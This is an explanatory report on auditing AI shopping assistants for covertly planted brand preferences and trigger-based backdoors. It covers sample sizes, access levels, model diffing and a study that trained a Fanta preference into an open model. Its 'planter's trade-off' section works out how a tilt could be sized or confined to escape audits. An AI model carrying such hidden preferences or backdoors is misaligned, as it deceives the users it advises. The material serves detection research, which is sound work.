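# Planted Brand Preferences and Backdoors in AI Assistants: Which Can an Audit Find, and What Can It Prove?

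## What a planted brand preference is, and what an audit would have to show

AI assistants answer shopping questions, and some can also place orders. They run on large language models, programs that have learned to write answers from large amounts of text. Whoever trains the model can change which products it recommends. A planted brand preference is a change that someone makes to those recommendations on purpose, for commercial gain, without telling the user. It resembles a backdoor, another hidden behaviour that auditors look for, which appears only when a particular input triggers it.

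Imagine two personal shopping agents, each running on its owner's computer. Each owner has the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The first agent is tilted toward brand X. It recommends X in 35% of the answers where X is a relevant option, while an untampered twin, trained the same way but with nothing added to favour X, would do so in 30%. The second agent has a backdoor. It gives the same advice as its own untampered twin until a rare phrase appears in the conversation, and then it recommends X every time. No single answer from the tilted agent looks odd, because X is a reasonable product that the twin also recommends. The backdoored agent's answers can look very odd after the phrase appears, but the owner may never type it.

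### Tilts, backdoors and triggers

A tilt is the difference, in percentage points, between how often a model recommends a brand and a stated reference rate. The tilted agent recommends X in 35% of its answers and its twin does so in 30%, so the agent has a tilt of 5 points toward X against its twin. A different reference can change the size or direction of the tilt. Against a competitor's model that recommends X in 40% of its answers, the same agent has a tilt of 5 points away from X.

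A brand preference can also arise without anyone intending it. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, list "commercial manipulation" among ten kinds of hidden intention in language models, such as a cooking assistant that mentions a particular branded appliance without disclosing a sponsorship. They add that covert influence can enter a model deliberately, through poisoned training data or covert fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on narrower material), or emerge unintentionally when developers train on human feedback. The user could see the same sentence about the appliance in either case.

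A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a specific input or situation, called the trigger. The glossary of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, adds, under the closely related term "trojan", that the trigger must be rare in normal use, or users would grow suspicious. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting government AI systems from tampering, gives examples ranging from an everyday phrase ("what do you mean?") to a string of random letters. An attacker can also require several triggers at once so that the behaviour does not appear during the developer's own tests. Ordinary background information can be a trigger too. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes models that change behaviour according to the current year in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the head of a conversation.

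A brand preference is conditional in a weak sense, because it shows only when the conversation turns to things the brand sells. For this reason, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) compare hidden preferences to triggered behaviours in *Distill to Detect*. They measure a preference rate (how often the bias shows on questions about its topic) and a leakage rate (how often it shows on unrelated questions), and they call a model stealthy if its preference rate is raised while its leakage rate stays normal. For an auditor of a general-purpose assistant who doesn't know which product category to ask about, the topic works much like a trigger. A shopping agent is easier to audit, because its owner asks about products every day and the auditor at least knows what kind of question to ask.

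Banerjee and Aarne rate constant bias as the least worrying form of planted behaviour, because evaluators can find it by prompting the model repeatedly on sensitive topics, while a backdoor can stay inactive throughout the evaluation. They are writing about political bias, but their reasoning also applies to brands, as does their caveat that any such assessment involves a subjective judgment about what counts as neutral. An auditor can calculate how many questions it takes to tell 35% from 30%, but needs more than statistics to decide whether 30% was the right share for X.

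### What the auditor can see

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort audits by how much of the system the auditor can see. In a black-box audit, the auditor can only ask questions, read the answers and count how often X comes up. Any customer of a closed service can do this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, partly because the answers reflect how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues object that there are far too many possible inputs to cover, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors. This objection applies more strongly to the backdoored agent than to the tilted one.

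Some services also return output probabilities. Before a model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then draws one. If a question invites a bare brand name, the auditor can read off something close to 0.35 or 0.30 directly instead of estimating it from many answers. In a longer reply, the brand name comes after many other words, each drawn at random, so the auditor has to sample many replies again. Casper and colleagues count access to sampling probabilities as "grey-box", while *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) uses "black-box" even for an auditor who receives the probability of every token but no weights.

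Only some AI services return token probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned them, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) reports usable first-token probabilities from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The other closed services in that test either rejected the request or answered without including probabilities.

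The owners of the two imaginary agents have more than this. They hold the weights, so they can run a white-box audit, in which they can compute the probability of any text, inspect the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and train it further. They may lack the base model, the earlier version that someone fine-tuned to make the suspected one. An auditor who has both models can do model diffing, which means working out what the fine-tuning changed. The base model is public in many cases, according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), but not in all.

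Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, offer a method for auditing a model when its base model is unavailable. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Then they run both models on a larger set of prompts and look for those where the activations still differ. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the fine-tuned model learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the backdoor, and the remaining differences concentrate around the trigger and closely related topics. The method suits the backdoored agent but looks much less promising for the tilted one. If the ordinary prompts include shopping questions, the fine-tuned model would presumably learn the tilt too, and the difference would vanish.

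### Influence as a difference between two probabilities

Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, give the most exact definition of what an audit is after. They define commercial influence as a causal effect, a shift in a model's output that serves an identifiable commercial interest beyond what the model would have produced otherwise:

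P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the promoted product, and P is the probability that the model recommends x or that x is finally chosen. The user's preferences are u, and c is the context, meaning the conversation, query or situation. The commercial intervention is π, which might be a payment that changes the ranking or a batch of training examples that praise x. The notation do(π), from the study of causation, means that someone carries out π while the rest of the set-up stays the same, which is a stronger condition than observing cases where π is present. The empty set, ∅, means no intervention, so both terms concern the same user with the same question and differ only in the intervention.

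For the tilted agent, the difference is 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05 on average across relevant questions. For the backdoored agent, it is 1.00 − 0.30 = 0.70 when c contains the phrase and zero otherwise. Suppose the phrase turns up once in a million relevant conversations. Over a million answers, the tilt brings X about 50,000 extra recommendations, and the backdoor brings less than one. Unless the seller can arrange for the phrase to appear, a backdoor would add very few shoe sales, which is the main reason to expect a commercially planted preference to be a tilt.

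The second term is difficult to observe, because a user gets one answer from one model and never sees the answer that the untampered model would have given. Often no untampered model exists. If the material favouring X entered the training data early, among billions of other documents, nobody trained a version without it.

Having the base model helps less than it might seem, because the base is not the twin. Fine-tuning changes many things besides the brand, and the gap between the suspect and its base is the sum of two parts:

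(suspect − base) = (suspect − twin) + (twin − base)

The planted tilt is the difference between how often the suspect and the twin recommend X. The difference between the twin and the base is the effect of honest fine-tuning. Suppose the suspect recommends X in 35% of answers and the twin in 30%, so the plant is 5 points. If the base recommended X in 27% of answers, an auditor comparing the suspect with the base would measure 8 points and overstate the plant by 3. If the base recommended X in 35%, the auditor would measure no difference and miss the plant.

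What counts as "no intervention" is also partly a convention. Qiu and Mei point out that a company can refuse all advertising and still run a model that outsiders steer, for instance by rewriting web pages so the model picks up their product. They consider the line between commercial framing and a model's ordinary biases inherently ambiguous, because both affect what an answer stresses and leaves out.

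### Four claims

An auditor who suspects a planted preference might want to assert any of these, in rising order of difficulty:

1. The model differs from a reference.
2. Quality does not explain the difference.
3. The difference serves a party with a stake.
4. Someone intended it.

Detection means showing that the model differs. The other claims belong to attribution, which means determining why it differs, and in particular whether a commercial interest is the cause.

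A simple test can detect that a service has changed but tell the auditor very little about why. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly send a service the single letter "x", record the probabilities for the first token of the reply, and test whether two batches of replies come from the same distribution. This detects a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, but new hardware or an edited system prompt could also trigger it, and Chauvin and colleagues deliberately don't try to tell these sources apart. Comparing weights raises a similar problem because, as *SilentCall* (2026) observes, fine-tuning always changes them. *SilentCall* therefore tests whether a suspect model's weights moved further than those of a benign twin, trained with the same recipe and the same data minus the poisoned half. *Diff Mining* (2026) adds that an auditor may face several unknown behaviours at once, including harmless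 quirks of style. A brand audit would therefore have to show a difference in recommendations of X.

The most obvious innocent explanation for such a difference is quality. X may have released a better shoe after the base model's training ended, and the fine-tuning data may have included the reviews. An auditor can test this by changing only the brand name and keeping the product description fixed. If the recommendation changes with the name, the listed features cannot be the reason, though the name may still be legitimate evidence about reliability or repairs. A dominated choice, in which the assistant recommends a product that is worse for the user than an alternative on some stated attribute and better on none, is stronger evidence of a planted preference.

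A planted preference is much easier to prove in a backdoored agent once someone has found the trigger. The auditor can ask the same question with and without the trigger phrase, and a nonsense string gives the agent no legitimate reason to recommend a different brand of shoes. A trigger made of ordinary context is weaker evidence, because a model that recommends X only when the date is in 2027 might be drawing on information about X's 2027 range.

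Every brand has an owner, so a bias toward any brand benefits an interested party. That benefit supports a claim of planting only if the party, or someone it pays, could influence the model. Talaei and colleagues name a service provider that prepares the fine-tuning data and a third party that trains the model on another model's outputs, but they allow that a bias may be a by-product of standard training. Qiu and Mei distinguish paid advertising, a platform's favouring of its own products, and steering by outsiders without the platform's help. These look similar to the user but call for different remedies: disclosure, antitrust enforcement and platform security, respectively.

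Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated groups off their list of leading threats, arguing that tampering with a model pays poorly compared with ransomware or data theft. That seems right for criminals who would first have to break in, but it applies less to a company that already trains the model and also sells the products it recommends.

Intent is the hardest claim to prove because most of the evidence for it lies outside the model. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for access to training data, documentation, source code and internal test results, and note that auditors can use these records to trace a problem to particular datasets and decisions. The owner of a shopping agent has the weights but none of these records. Even with the records, intent can be unclear. Ten thousand invented conversations praising X would be hard to explain innocently, but X might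 just happen to do well in a large set of real reviews. Intent is again easier to infer for a backdoor, because it is hard to think of an innocent process that would make a recommendation depend on one arbitrary phrase.

### What to compare the model with

Each of these claims depends on comparing the suspected model with something else, called the reference. The choice of reference limits which claims the audit can support.

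| Reference | What a gap would show | What could still explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | Later training moved the recommendations | The training taught the model something true about X |
| Untampered twin | The material that the twin lacks moved them | An honest reason for using that material |
| Other companies' models | The model is out of line with its competitors | Different training text, or a tilt that the competitors share |
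| Quality benchmark | The model ranks X above its score | The benchmark misses something that users value |
| Price | The model recommends a dearer option | The dearer option is better in a way the test ignores |
| Later outcomes | The favoured options turned out worse | Bad luck or honest error |

Researchers who plant a behaviour themselves have the best reference models, because they know what they changed. Talaei and colleagues compare a model carrying a planted preference with its known base. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents 56 models with hidden behaviours, from flattery that shows in many answers to loyalties that surface only in particular contexts. It compares them with the same model without the extra training, which is strictly the base model rather than a twin that went through everything except the plant. For preferences that nobody planted, *How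 Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) follows brand preference from the base model to the finished one.

Outsiders usually have no base version of a closed commercial model to compare it with. If they suspect that a model favours its own maker's products, they can use other companies' models or benchmark scores for comparison. If they suspect that an assistant favours a sponsor's flights, they can check the fares. An outcome test checks whether favoured options later turn out worse than the other options recommended. It doesn't require a second copy of the adviser, so it also works on human advisers, such as a stock analyst whose picks have a market price a year later.

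## How many questions it takes to find a small tilt or a rare trigger

The tilted agent recommends brand X in 35% of relevant answers, and its untampered twin does so in 30%. If an auditor asks each 100 shopping questions, there is about a one in five chance that the twin will recommend X more often than the tilted agent. Answers vary by chance, and 100 are too few for that variation to average out.

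Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when two models behave identically, and wants an 80% chance of noticing the tilt when it is real. Statisticians call the second figure the power of the test. The auditor then needs this many answers from each agent:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.35 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.70) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), so the middle bracket measures how much the two models' answers vary by chance. The divisor is the square of the tilt. A tilt is easier to detect when the brand starts from a low rate. A rise from 2% to 7% is also five points, but detecting it would take only about 270 answers per model.

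*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026), a protocol for auditing brand recommendations by asking the same question many times, puts the average price of a commercial model's answer at half a cent. At that price, 1,370 answers from each of the two agents cost about $14 in total.

For the backdoored agent, if a fraction f of the auditor's prompts contain the trigger, the chance that all n prompts miss it is (1 − f)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/f, so if one prompt per million contains the trigger, the auditor needs about three million prompts, or $15,000, for a 95% chance of including it. The 1,370 questions that would probably reveal the tilt have about a 0.14% chance of including the trigger.

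Even three million is an underestimate. The twin recommends X 30% of the time, so one more recommendation of X would not stand out among three million answers. To notice anything odd, the auditor would have to repeat the prompt containing the trigger several times, then try it without the phrase. f also depends on the auditor's prompts as well as on the trigger. There are about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ strings of ten letters, and ordinary shopping questions will almost certainly not contain the right one.

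The same limit applies to rare behaviour of any kind. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that if a behaviour is much rarer than 1/n, n samples will almost always contain no instance of it, so the auditor can't tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves a version for models that respond to a hidden condition. With m test prompts and a trigger rate of ε, any black-box estimate of the risk has an expected error of at least a constant times (1 − ε)ᵐ, the chance that every prompt misses the trigger. For small ε, that chance is about 0.37 after 1/ε prompts and 0.05 after 3/ε.

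Some researchers try to extrapolate instead. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that evaluations use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Its method measures how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, then projects how likely the worst queries in a much larger set would be to produce it. This should work when the risk rises gradually across queries. But a trigger phrase makes the risk jump, and queries without the phrase probably give no warning of it.

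### Testing many brands at once

An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular brand has to test many. Testing ten brands in each of the 42 categories that *How Language Models Learn Taste* covers, from soda to cloud providers, would take 420 comparisons. At the 5% level, about 21 of them would look significant by chance even if nobody had tampered with the model.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 420 tests, the 1.96 in the formula becomes 3.85, and the number of answers needed for each test rises from 1,370 to about 3,850, only 2.8 times as many. One set of answers covers all ten brands in a category, so the whole audit takes about 162,000 answers per model.

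*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers two alternatives to the Bonferroni correction and applies them to every comparison the user ran, including those the user might prefer not to report. Holm's method ranks the results and relaxes the threshold slightly after each success. It hardly helps to find a single planted brand, because the strongest result must still pass the full Bonferroni threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the share of false alarms among the brands it flags, and it becomes more lenient as more real differences turn up. That could be a problem in a brand audit, because a fine-tuned model may differ from its base on dozens of brands for innocent reasons, and no correction for chance will remove those brands from the list.

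### Repeats, rewordings and unrelated questions

The figure of 1,370 assumes that every answer comes from a new question, drawn from the questions that customers really ask. It is tempting to write 137 questions and ask each one ten times. But answers to the same wording tend to agree, so the tenth adds less information than the first. If any two answers to the same wording have a correlation of 0.3, ten repeats multiply the number of answers needed by

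1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7

Survey statisticians call this multiplier the design effect. The auditor now needs about 5,080 answers from each model, spread over 508 wordings. With only 137 wordings, the chance of detecting the tilt drops from 80% to about 31%. An auditor who wrongly treats the repeats as independent will also raise a false alarm on nearly a third of clean models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports a similar design effect, about 3.5, on a real maths test that repeats each question in many languages. The correct margin of error was 1.9 times the one calculated by treating the answers as independent.

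The 0.3 is an assumption, and the true value depends heavily on how the questions differ. Żatuchin's data include 250 different questions, each put to three models five times. Differences between model-question combinations accounted for 84% of the variation in how many brands an answer named, and the rest was run-to-run noise. For five versions of one Valentine's gift question put to Gemini, differences between versions accounted for only 7%, though five versions are too few for a reliable estimate. Asking each question ten times instead of once would multiply the number of answers needed by about 8.5 in the first case and 1.6 in the second. Both estimates are based on the number of brands in an answer, so they are only a rough guide when measuring how often one brand appears.

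Żatuchin originally recommended fixed numbers of repeats, then withdrew them after discovering that they were based on synthetic data. The corrected advice is to run a pilot of about ten repeats, estimate the variance within and between questions, and use those estimates to calculate how many repeats are needed. On three outside datasets, none about brands, this kind of calculation predicted the reliability of larger samples in 37 of 39 cases. Żatuchin's company, Rankfor.AI, sells a product that uses the protocol.

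That rule gives the number of repeats needed to tell questions apart, which is easier than telling two models apart on one question. Żatuchin simulated audits of the harder kind, with a single prompt and five runs on each side, and they detected even a "large" effect only 15% to 19% of the time. Effect size there is measured by Cliff's delta, which equals the difference in rates when the outcome is yes or no. The tilt therefore scores 0.05, about a tenth of the 0.474 that counts as large.

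Rewording a question can change a recommendation list far more than a five-point tilt would. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) tested about 20 buying questions, each reworded about five ways, in some 6,000 runs on an OpenAI and an Anthropic model. It measured the overlap between two lists as the number of brands on both divided by the number of different brands across the two. Repeating a prompt exactly gave an overlap of 0.50 to 0.61, which for two lists of ten brands means roughly seven in common. A cosmetic change, such as "top CRM" for "best CRM" (software for managing customers), gave 0.288 (95% interval 0.215 to 0.361), or four to five brands in common. Adding a constraint, such as a region or a company size, gave 0.135, or two to three brands in common.

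The same prompt sent to the two companies' models gave an overlap of 0.33, slightly higher than the overlap after a cosmetic rewording within one company. If an auditor asks the suspect model for the "best" shoes and the reference model for the "top" shoes, the wording alone could produce a gap that looks like a planted tilt.

Both models searched the web, however, and part of the instability presumably came from the search results. *How Language Models Learn Taste* reports more stable answers from models without search. Rewording the request for a recommendation left the most common brand across 14 models unchanged in 34 to 36 of 39 categories. That measure is also less sensitive, because it pools many models and looks only at the top brand, which a five-point shift in one model could easily leave unchanged.

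Knowing the product category matters a great deal, because unrelated questions increase the number of answers an audit needs. Suppose only 1% of a general assistant's conversations concern running shoes, and X never comes up in the others. In a random sample of conversations, the tilted assistant recommends X in 0.35% of answers and its twin in 0.30%, and telling these apart takes about 200,000 answers per model. Discarding the irrelevant answers first would reduce that to 137,000. Asking only about running shoes brings it back to 1,370.

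### The planter's trade-off

Whoever plants the tilt also chooses its size. The commercial gain is proportional to the tilt, while the number of answers an auditor needs is roughly proportional to one over the tilt squared. Cutting the tilt from five points to one therefore reduces the gain by four fifths, but the auditor needs about 24 times as many answers to detect it.

| Tilt from a 30% start | Extra recommendations per million relevant answers | Answers needed from each model | Cost for two models at half a cent per answer |
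| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 100,000 | 350 | $4 |
| 5 points | 50,000 | 1,370 | $14 |
| 2 points | 20,000 | 8,400 | $84 |
| 1 point | 10,000 | 33,300 | $330 |
| 0.5 points | 5,000 | 132,000 | $1,320 |

The last column suggests that the planter can't count on the auditor running out of money. But a one-point tilt is hard to prove deliberate, because many other things can move a recommendation rate by a point, including honest fine-tuning and a slightly different mix of questions. With 33,000 answers from each model, the auditor will detect those differences too.

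The service may also change during the audit. Chauvin and colleagues sent hourly requests to 189 model endpoints over more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Almost all affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. An auditor who samples the suspect in March and the reference in June might be measuring an update, so alternating between the two is safer.

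The planter can instead confine the tilt to certain users or products. If it applies only to the 10% of shoe buyers who mention marathon training, the gap across all shoe buyers falls to half a point, and the auditor needs about 132,000 answers per model. The planter loses nine tenths of the gain, but the auditor needs almost a hundred times as many answers. If the tilt applies to only 1% of buyers, the auditor needs about 13 million. The other shoe buyers hide the tilt much better than unrelated conversations do, because they still hear about X 30% of the time and so add noise to the count, while a conversation about recipes adds almost none.

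An auditor who thinks to check marathon runners separately needs only 1,370 answers about them. The tilt here resembles a backdoor triggered by marathon training, and the hard part is guessing that condition.

Confining the tilt to a tenth of buyers does not help a planter who wants the original gain. The planter would have to raise the tilt among those buyers to 50 points, which would bring the average gap back to five points, and 1,370 answers to ordinary buyers' questions would be enough to detect it. This holds as long as the auditor's questions resemble the customers' questions, because the auditor then counts the same extra recommendations that earn the planter money.

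The planter escapes detection only if the auditor's questions differ from the users' questions. For example, a tilt might act only on signed-in users with a purchase history, while the auditor tests from a new account. The auditor would then see no tilt, however many questions they asked.

### Tests for changed behaviour

An auditor may not want to fix the number of questions in advance. But checking after every batch and stopping at the first significant result raises the false-alarm rate, because each check is another chance to get a significant result by luck. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by treating the audit as a series of bets against the claim that two models behave alike. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and raises the alarm if it reaches 20. If the models do behave alike, no betting strategy makes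 money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%.

In a simplified version for the tilted agent, the auditor puts each question to both the agent and its twin. The auditor multiplies the wealth by 1.1 if only the agent recommends X, multiplies it by 0.9 if only the twin does, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If the agent recommends X 35% of the time and the twin 30%, the wealth grows by about 0.28% per question and typically reaches 20 after roughly 1,070 questions. The fixed test needs a comparable number, but a larger tilt would end this audit sooner. In the real method, a small neural network learns from earlier batches how to bet.

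Richter and colleagues tried this on three open models that they had fine-tuned to remove safety training, and scored the toxicity of the answers. With up to 2,000 samples, the test caught almost 80% of even the least altered versions of Llama 3, and false alarms stayed below 5%.

The test also has a tolerance setting, which lets the auditor ignore changes up to a chosen size. This is useful when the only reference is the base model. In the earlier example, honest fine-tuning moved X from 27% to 30%, and a tolerance of three points would keep the test from flagging that change. But the auditor has to choose the tolerance without knowing how much of the change came from honest fine-tuning, and a planter who knew the tolerance could keep the tilt just below it.

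Other tests look for any kind of change. *You've Changed* (2025) uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the distributions of psycholinguistic features in two sets of text. The test responds to differences in average, spread or shape. A model that recommends X instead of another brand in otherwise similar prose might score the same on these features.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts on which the model is almost undecided between two first tokens. The temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, is set to its minimum so that the model picks the more likely token. A tiny change to the model can then determine which token it picks. On most of the commercial services tested, finding such prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests, and monitoring cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only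 the model's answers.

The same thing could happen with a shopping question. Suppose that on one question the twin gives X a probability of 30% and a rival 32%, while the tilted agent gives X 35% and the rival 31%. At zero temperature, the twin always names the rival and the tilted agent always names X. A few answers would reveal the change but make a five-point tilt look like a hundred-point one. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise because it can change the average. It can also turn noise within questions into differences between questions, which can't be removed by repeating each question as the noise could.

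### What holding the weights changes

For short answers, an owner with the weights can use the output probabilities and skip the sampling. An owner who also has the base model can put identical wordings to both and compare them one by one. Miller's formula shows how much each step helps:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K + σ²_B/K) / δ²

Here n is the number of wordings, δ is the gap to detect and K is the number of answers to each wording. The two σ² terms are the sampling noise in models A and B, and ω² is the variance across wordings of the true gap between the models. Taking more answers to each wording shrinks the noise terms, and using output probabilities instead of sampled answers removes them. Neither changes ω², which is smaller when both models favour X on the same wordings.

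The table applies the formula to a five-point gap between 35% and 30%. It uses the earlier correlation of 0.3 between answers to the same wording and an assumed correlation of 0.9 between the two models' rates for X across wordings.

| How the auditor compares the models | Wordings needed | Sampled answers per model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different wordings for each model, one answer each | 1,370 | 1,370 |
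| Different wordings for each model, ten answers each | 508 | 5,080 |
| Same wordings, one answer each | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Same wordings, ten answers each | 138 | 1,380 |
| Same wordings, output probabilities | 42 | 0 |

The auditor still needs 42 wordings because the gap varies from one wording to the next. Under these assumptions, it averages five points, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the correlation between the models were 0.5, the auditor would need about 206 wordings.

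A correlation of 0.9 seems reasonable for a model and its close relative. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared two training runs from the same checkpoint on a set of programming tasks. The choice of questions contributed about a sixth as much error as sampling did, compared with about a fifth in the example above. Wang estimates that on another coding test, pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest detectable difference between typical models from 11 points to between 2 and 4. It is unknown whether shopping questions behave like programming tasks.

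An auditor can use pairing without access to the weights, as long as a reference model is available to answer the same questions. Measuring output probabilities requires the weights unless the service provides the probabilities, and the results can mislead. *How Language Models Learn Taste* compared output probabilities with sampled answers on lists of brands. For OLMo 3 7B, an open model, after one stage of training, the share of a particular set of brands was 51% by output probabilities and 36% in sampled answers. This 15-point gap is three times the size of the tilt. In most of the other comparisons, the two measurements were within four points of each other. An auditor who finds a tilt in the probabilities should therefore check that it also appears in full answers, which means sampling again.

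The 42 wordings would show no difference for the backdoored agent, since its probabilities match its twin's until the trigger phrase appears. Researchers can estimate very small probabilities without waiting for the event to occur. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers the range from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹, where ordinary sampling is impractical. One approach breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps and multiplies their probabilities. It needs a score that rises as a prompt gets closer to producing the behaviour. An arbitrary trigger phrase may not provide one, because a prompt containing most of the phrase may have no more effect than one containing none of it.

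## A preference for Fanta trained into an open model

An auditor who has the model's weights and suspects a preference for one running shoe may need only 42 questions. Talaei and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the auditor doesn't know what kind of product to ask about. They trained a preference for Fanta into Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and had two automated agents look for it. They also trained a preference for owls into a separate copy.

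The planted model mentioned Fanta in half of its answers to 50 questions about soda preferences. Talaei and colleagues give no figure for the original model, reporting only that they chose Fanta because it was not among that model's dominant preferences. If the original named Fanta in 5% of answers, the tilt was 45 points, nine times that of the imaginary shopping agent. The tilt might have been larger, because *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) warns that direct questions can miss most of a transferred preference, especially when only an exact keyword counts. On 60 questions about unrelated subjects, the planted model mentioned Fanta no more than the original did.

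### Squeezing the difference into a small add-on

On unrelated questions, the planted model writes much the same text as its base, but the probabilities behind the text differ slightly. *Distill to Detect* exaggerates that difference until it shows up in ordinary answers:

1. Collect 5,000 everyday instructions that have nothing to do with the preference.
2. Freeze the base model and attach a "cartridge", a small set of trainable numbers that acts like a short text placed before every conversation. The best cartridge was the size of 16 tokens.
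3. Train only the cartridge, so that the base model's probabilities come as close as possible to the suspect's.
4. Let an auditor talk to the base model with the cartridge attached.

The third step minimises

L(α) = E_x [ Σ_y P_S(y | x) × log( P_S(y | x) / P_α(y | x) ) ]

Here x is the text so far and y is a possible next token. P_S is the suspect's probability for that token, P_α is the probability from the base model with cartridge α, and E_x is an average over the texts. The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge.

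A perfect copy would be useless, because it would hide the preference as well as the suspect does. The method relies on the cartridge being too small to make one. To see what it leaves out, imagine a table with a row for every text and a column for every token. Each entry is the amount by which training changed that token's log-probability:

Δ(y, x) = log P_S(y | x) − log P_base(y | x)

Talaei and colleagues assume that this table is the sum of two parts, Δ_bias and Δ_res. The first is the preference, which they take to be low-rank, meaning that a few patterns repeated across the rows account for nearly all of it. A small increase for Fanta in every row would be one such pattern. The second part contains all the other effects of training, spread over many weak patterns. On unrelated texts, some of these push Fanta back down, so the model doesn't mention it there.

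Suppose that on unrelated texts the preference raises Fanta's log-probability by 1.0 and the other changes lower it by 0.8, so the suspect shows a net rise of only 0.2. A cartridge that captures only the preference would show the full 1.0. One that also captures half of the other changes would show 0.6, and a complete copy would show 0.2. A cartridge that is too small can't hold even the preference. The best size is therefore roughly where the cartridge can hold the preference and little else.

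The experiments partly support this account. In the owl model, the eight strongest patterns contained 86% of the change in owl-related tokens but only 51% of the change overall. Among cartridges of 4 to 64 tokens, amplification peaked at 16 tokens.

But size can't be the whole explanation. Talaei and colleagues also tried LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model through small added matrices, at sizes from rank 1 to rank 256. The rank-64 version named Fanta in 74% of soda answers, yet the Petri agent found the preference in at most 47% of sessions at any rank, even the smallest. Talaei and colleagues attribute the cartridge's better results to a match between the cartridge and the way they planted the preference, and they expect the method may work less well on preferences planted in other ways. An auditor of a commercial model wouldn't know whether such a match existed.

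### What the auditors found

The two agents were Petri, which questions a model over many conversations, and the investigator from the AuditBench benchmark. A session counted as a detection only if the agent named the planted preference in its conclusion.

| Model and preference | Agent | Suspected model | Base model with cartridge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, Fanta | Petri | 33% | 100% |
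| Llama, Fanta | AuditBench | 17% | 67% |
| Llama, owls | Petri | 37% | 70% |
| Llama, owls | AuditBench | 13% | 30% |
| Qwen3, Fanta | Petri | 8% | 47% |
| Qwen3, owls | Petri | 12% | 40% |

Each Llama percentage comes from 30 sessions with a single trained model, so it measures how reliably the agent finds that model's preference, not how often the method would work across many models with planted preferences. Petri's detection rate similarly rose from 30% to 100% on a second model, in which the Fanta preference was planted slightly differently.

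The result for Qwen3, another open model, is much weaker. The suspect named Fanta in 82% of soda answers, and the version with the cartridge did so in 72%. Petri still missed the preference in more than half of its sessions with the cartridge. Evidently, the agent can miss even a strong soda preference if it doesn't ask about soda or doesn't recognise the pattern.

The agents also had some help. Petri normally looks for harmful behaviour such as deception, so Talaei and colleagues rewrote its instructions. All five versions told the agent that the model had a hidden preference or bias, and two listed drinks and brands as possible subjects. These hints are hard to reconcile with their statement that neither agent received a nearby category. The help was the same with and without the cartridge, so it doesn't explain the improvement, but a real auditor wouldn't know there was anything to find.

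### False alarms and honest fine-tuning

Talaei and colleagues report no audits of a clean model, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The planted models give some reason for concern, because in about a quarter of sessions the agent concluded that the model favoured nuclear energy, which nobody had planted. In about 60% of those sessions, this was its only conclusion. An owner auditing the Fanta model without the cartridge might therefore see the agent name Fanta in a third of sessions and nuclear power in a quarter. With the cartridge, the agent named Fanta in every Petri session, which is much more convincing.

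Auditors would also need to run the cartridge procedure on a clean model. Training makes the cartridge reproduce the strongest consistent difference from the base model, whatever that difference is. If an outdoor retailer honestly fine-tuned a model on hiking advice, the cartridge might produce a model that keeps bringing up boots. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, lists a related difficulty with all such comparisons, which is telling whether fine-tuning created a feature found in the fine-tuned model.

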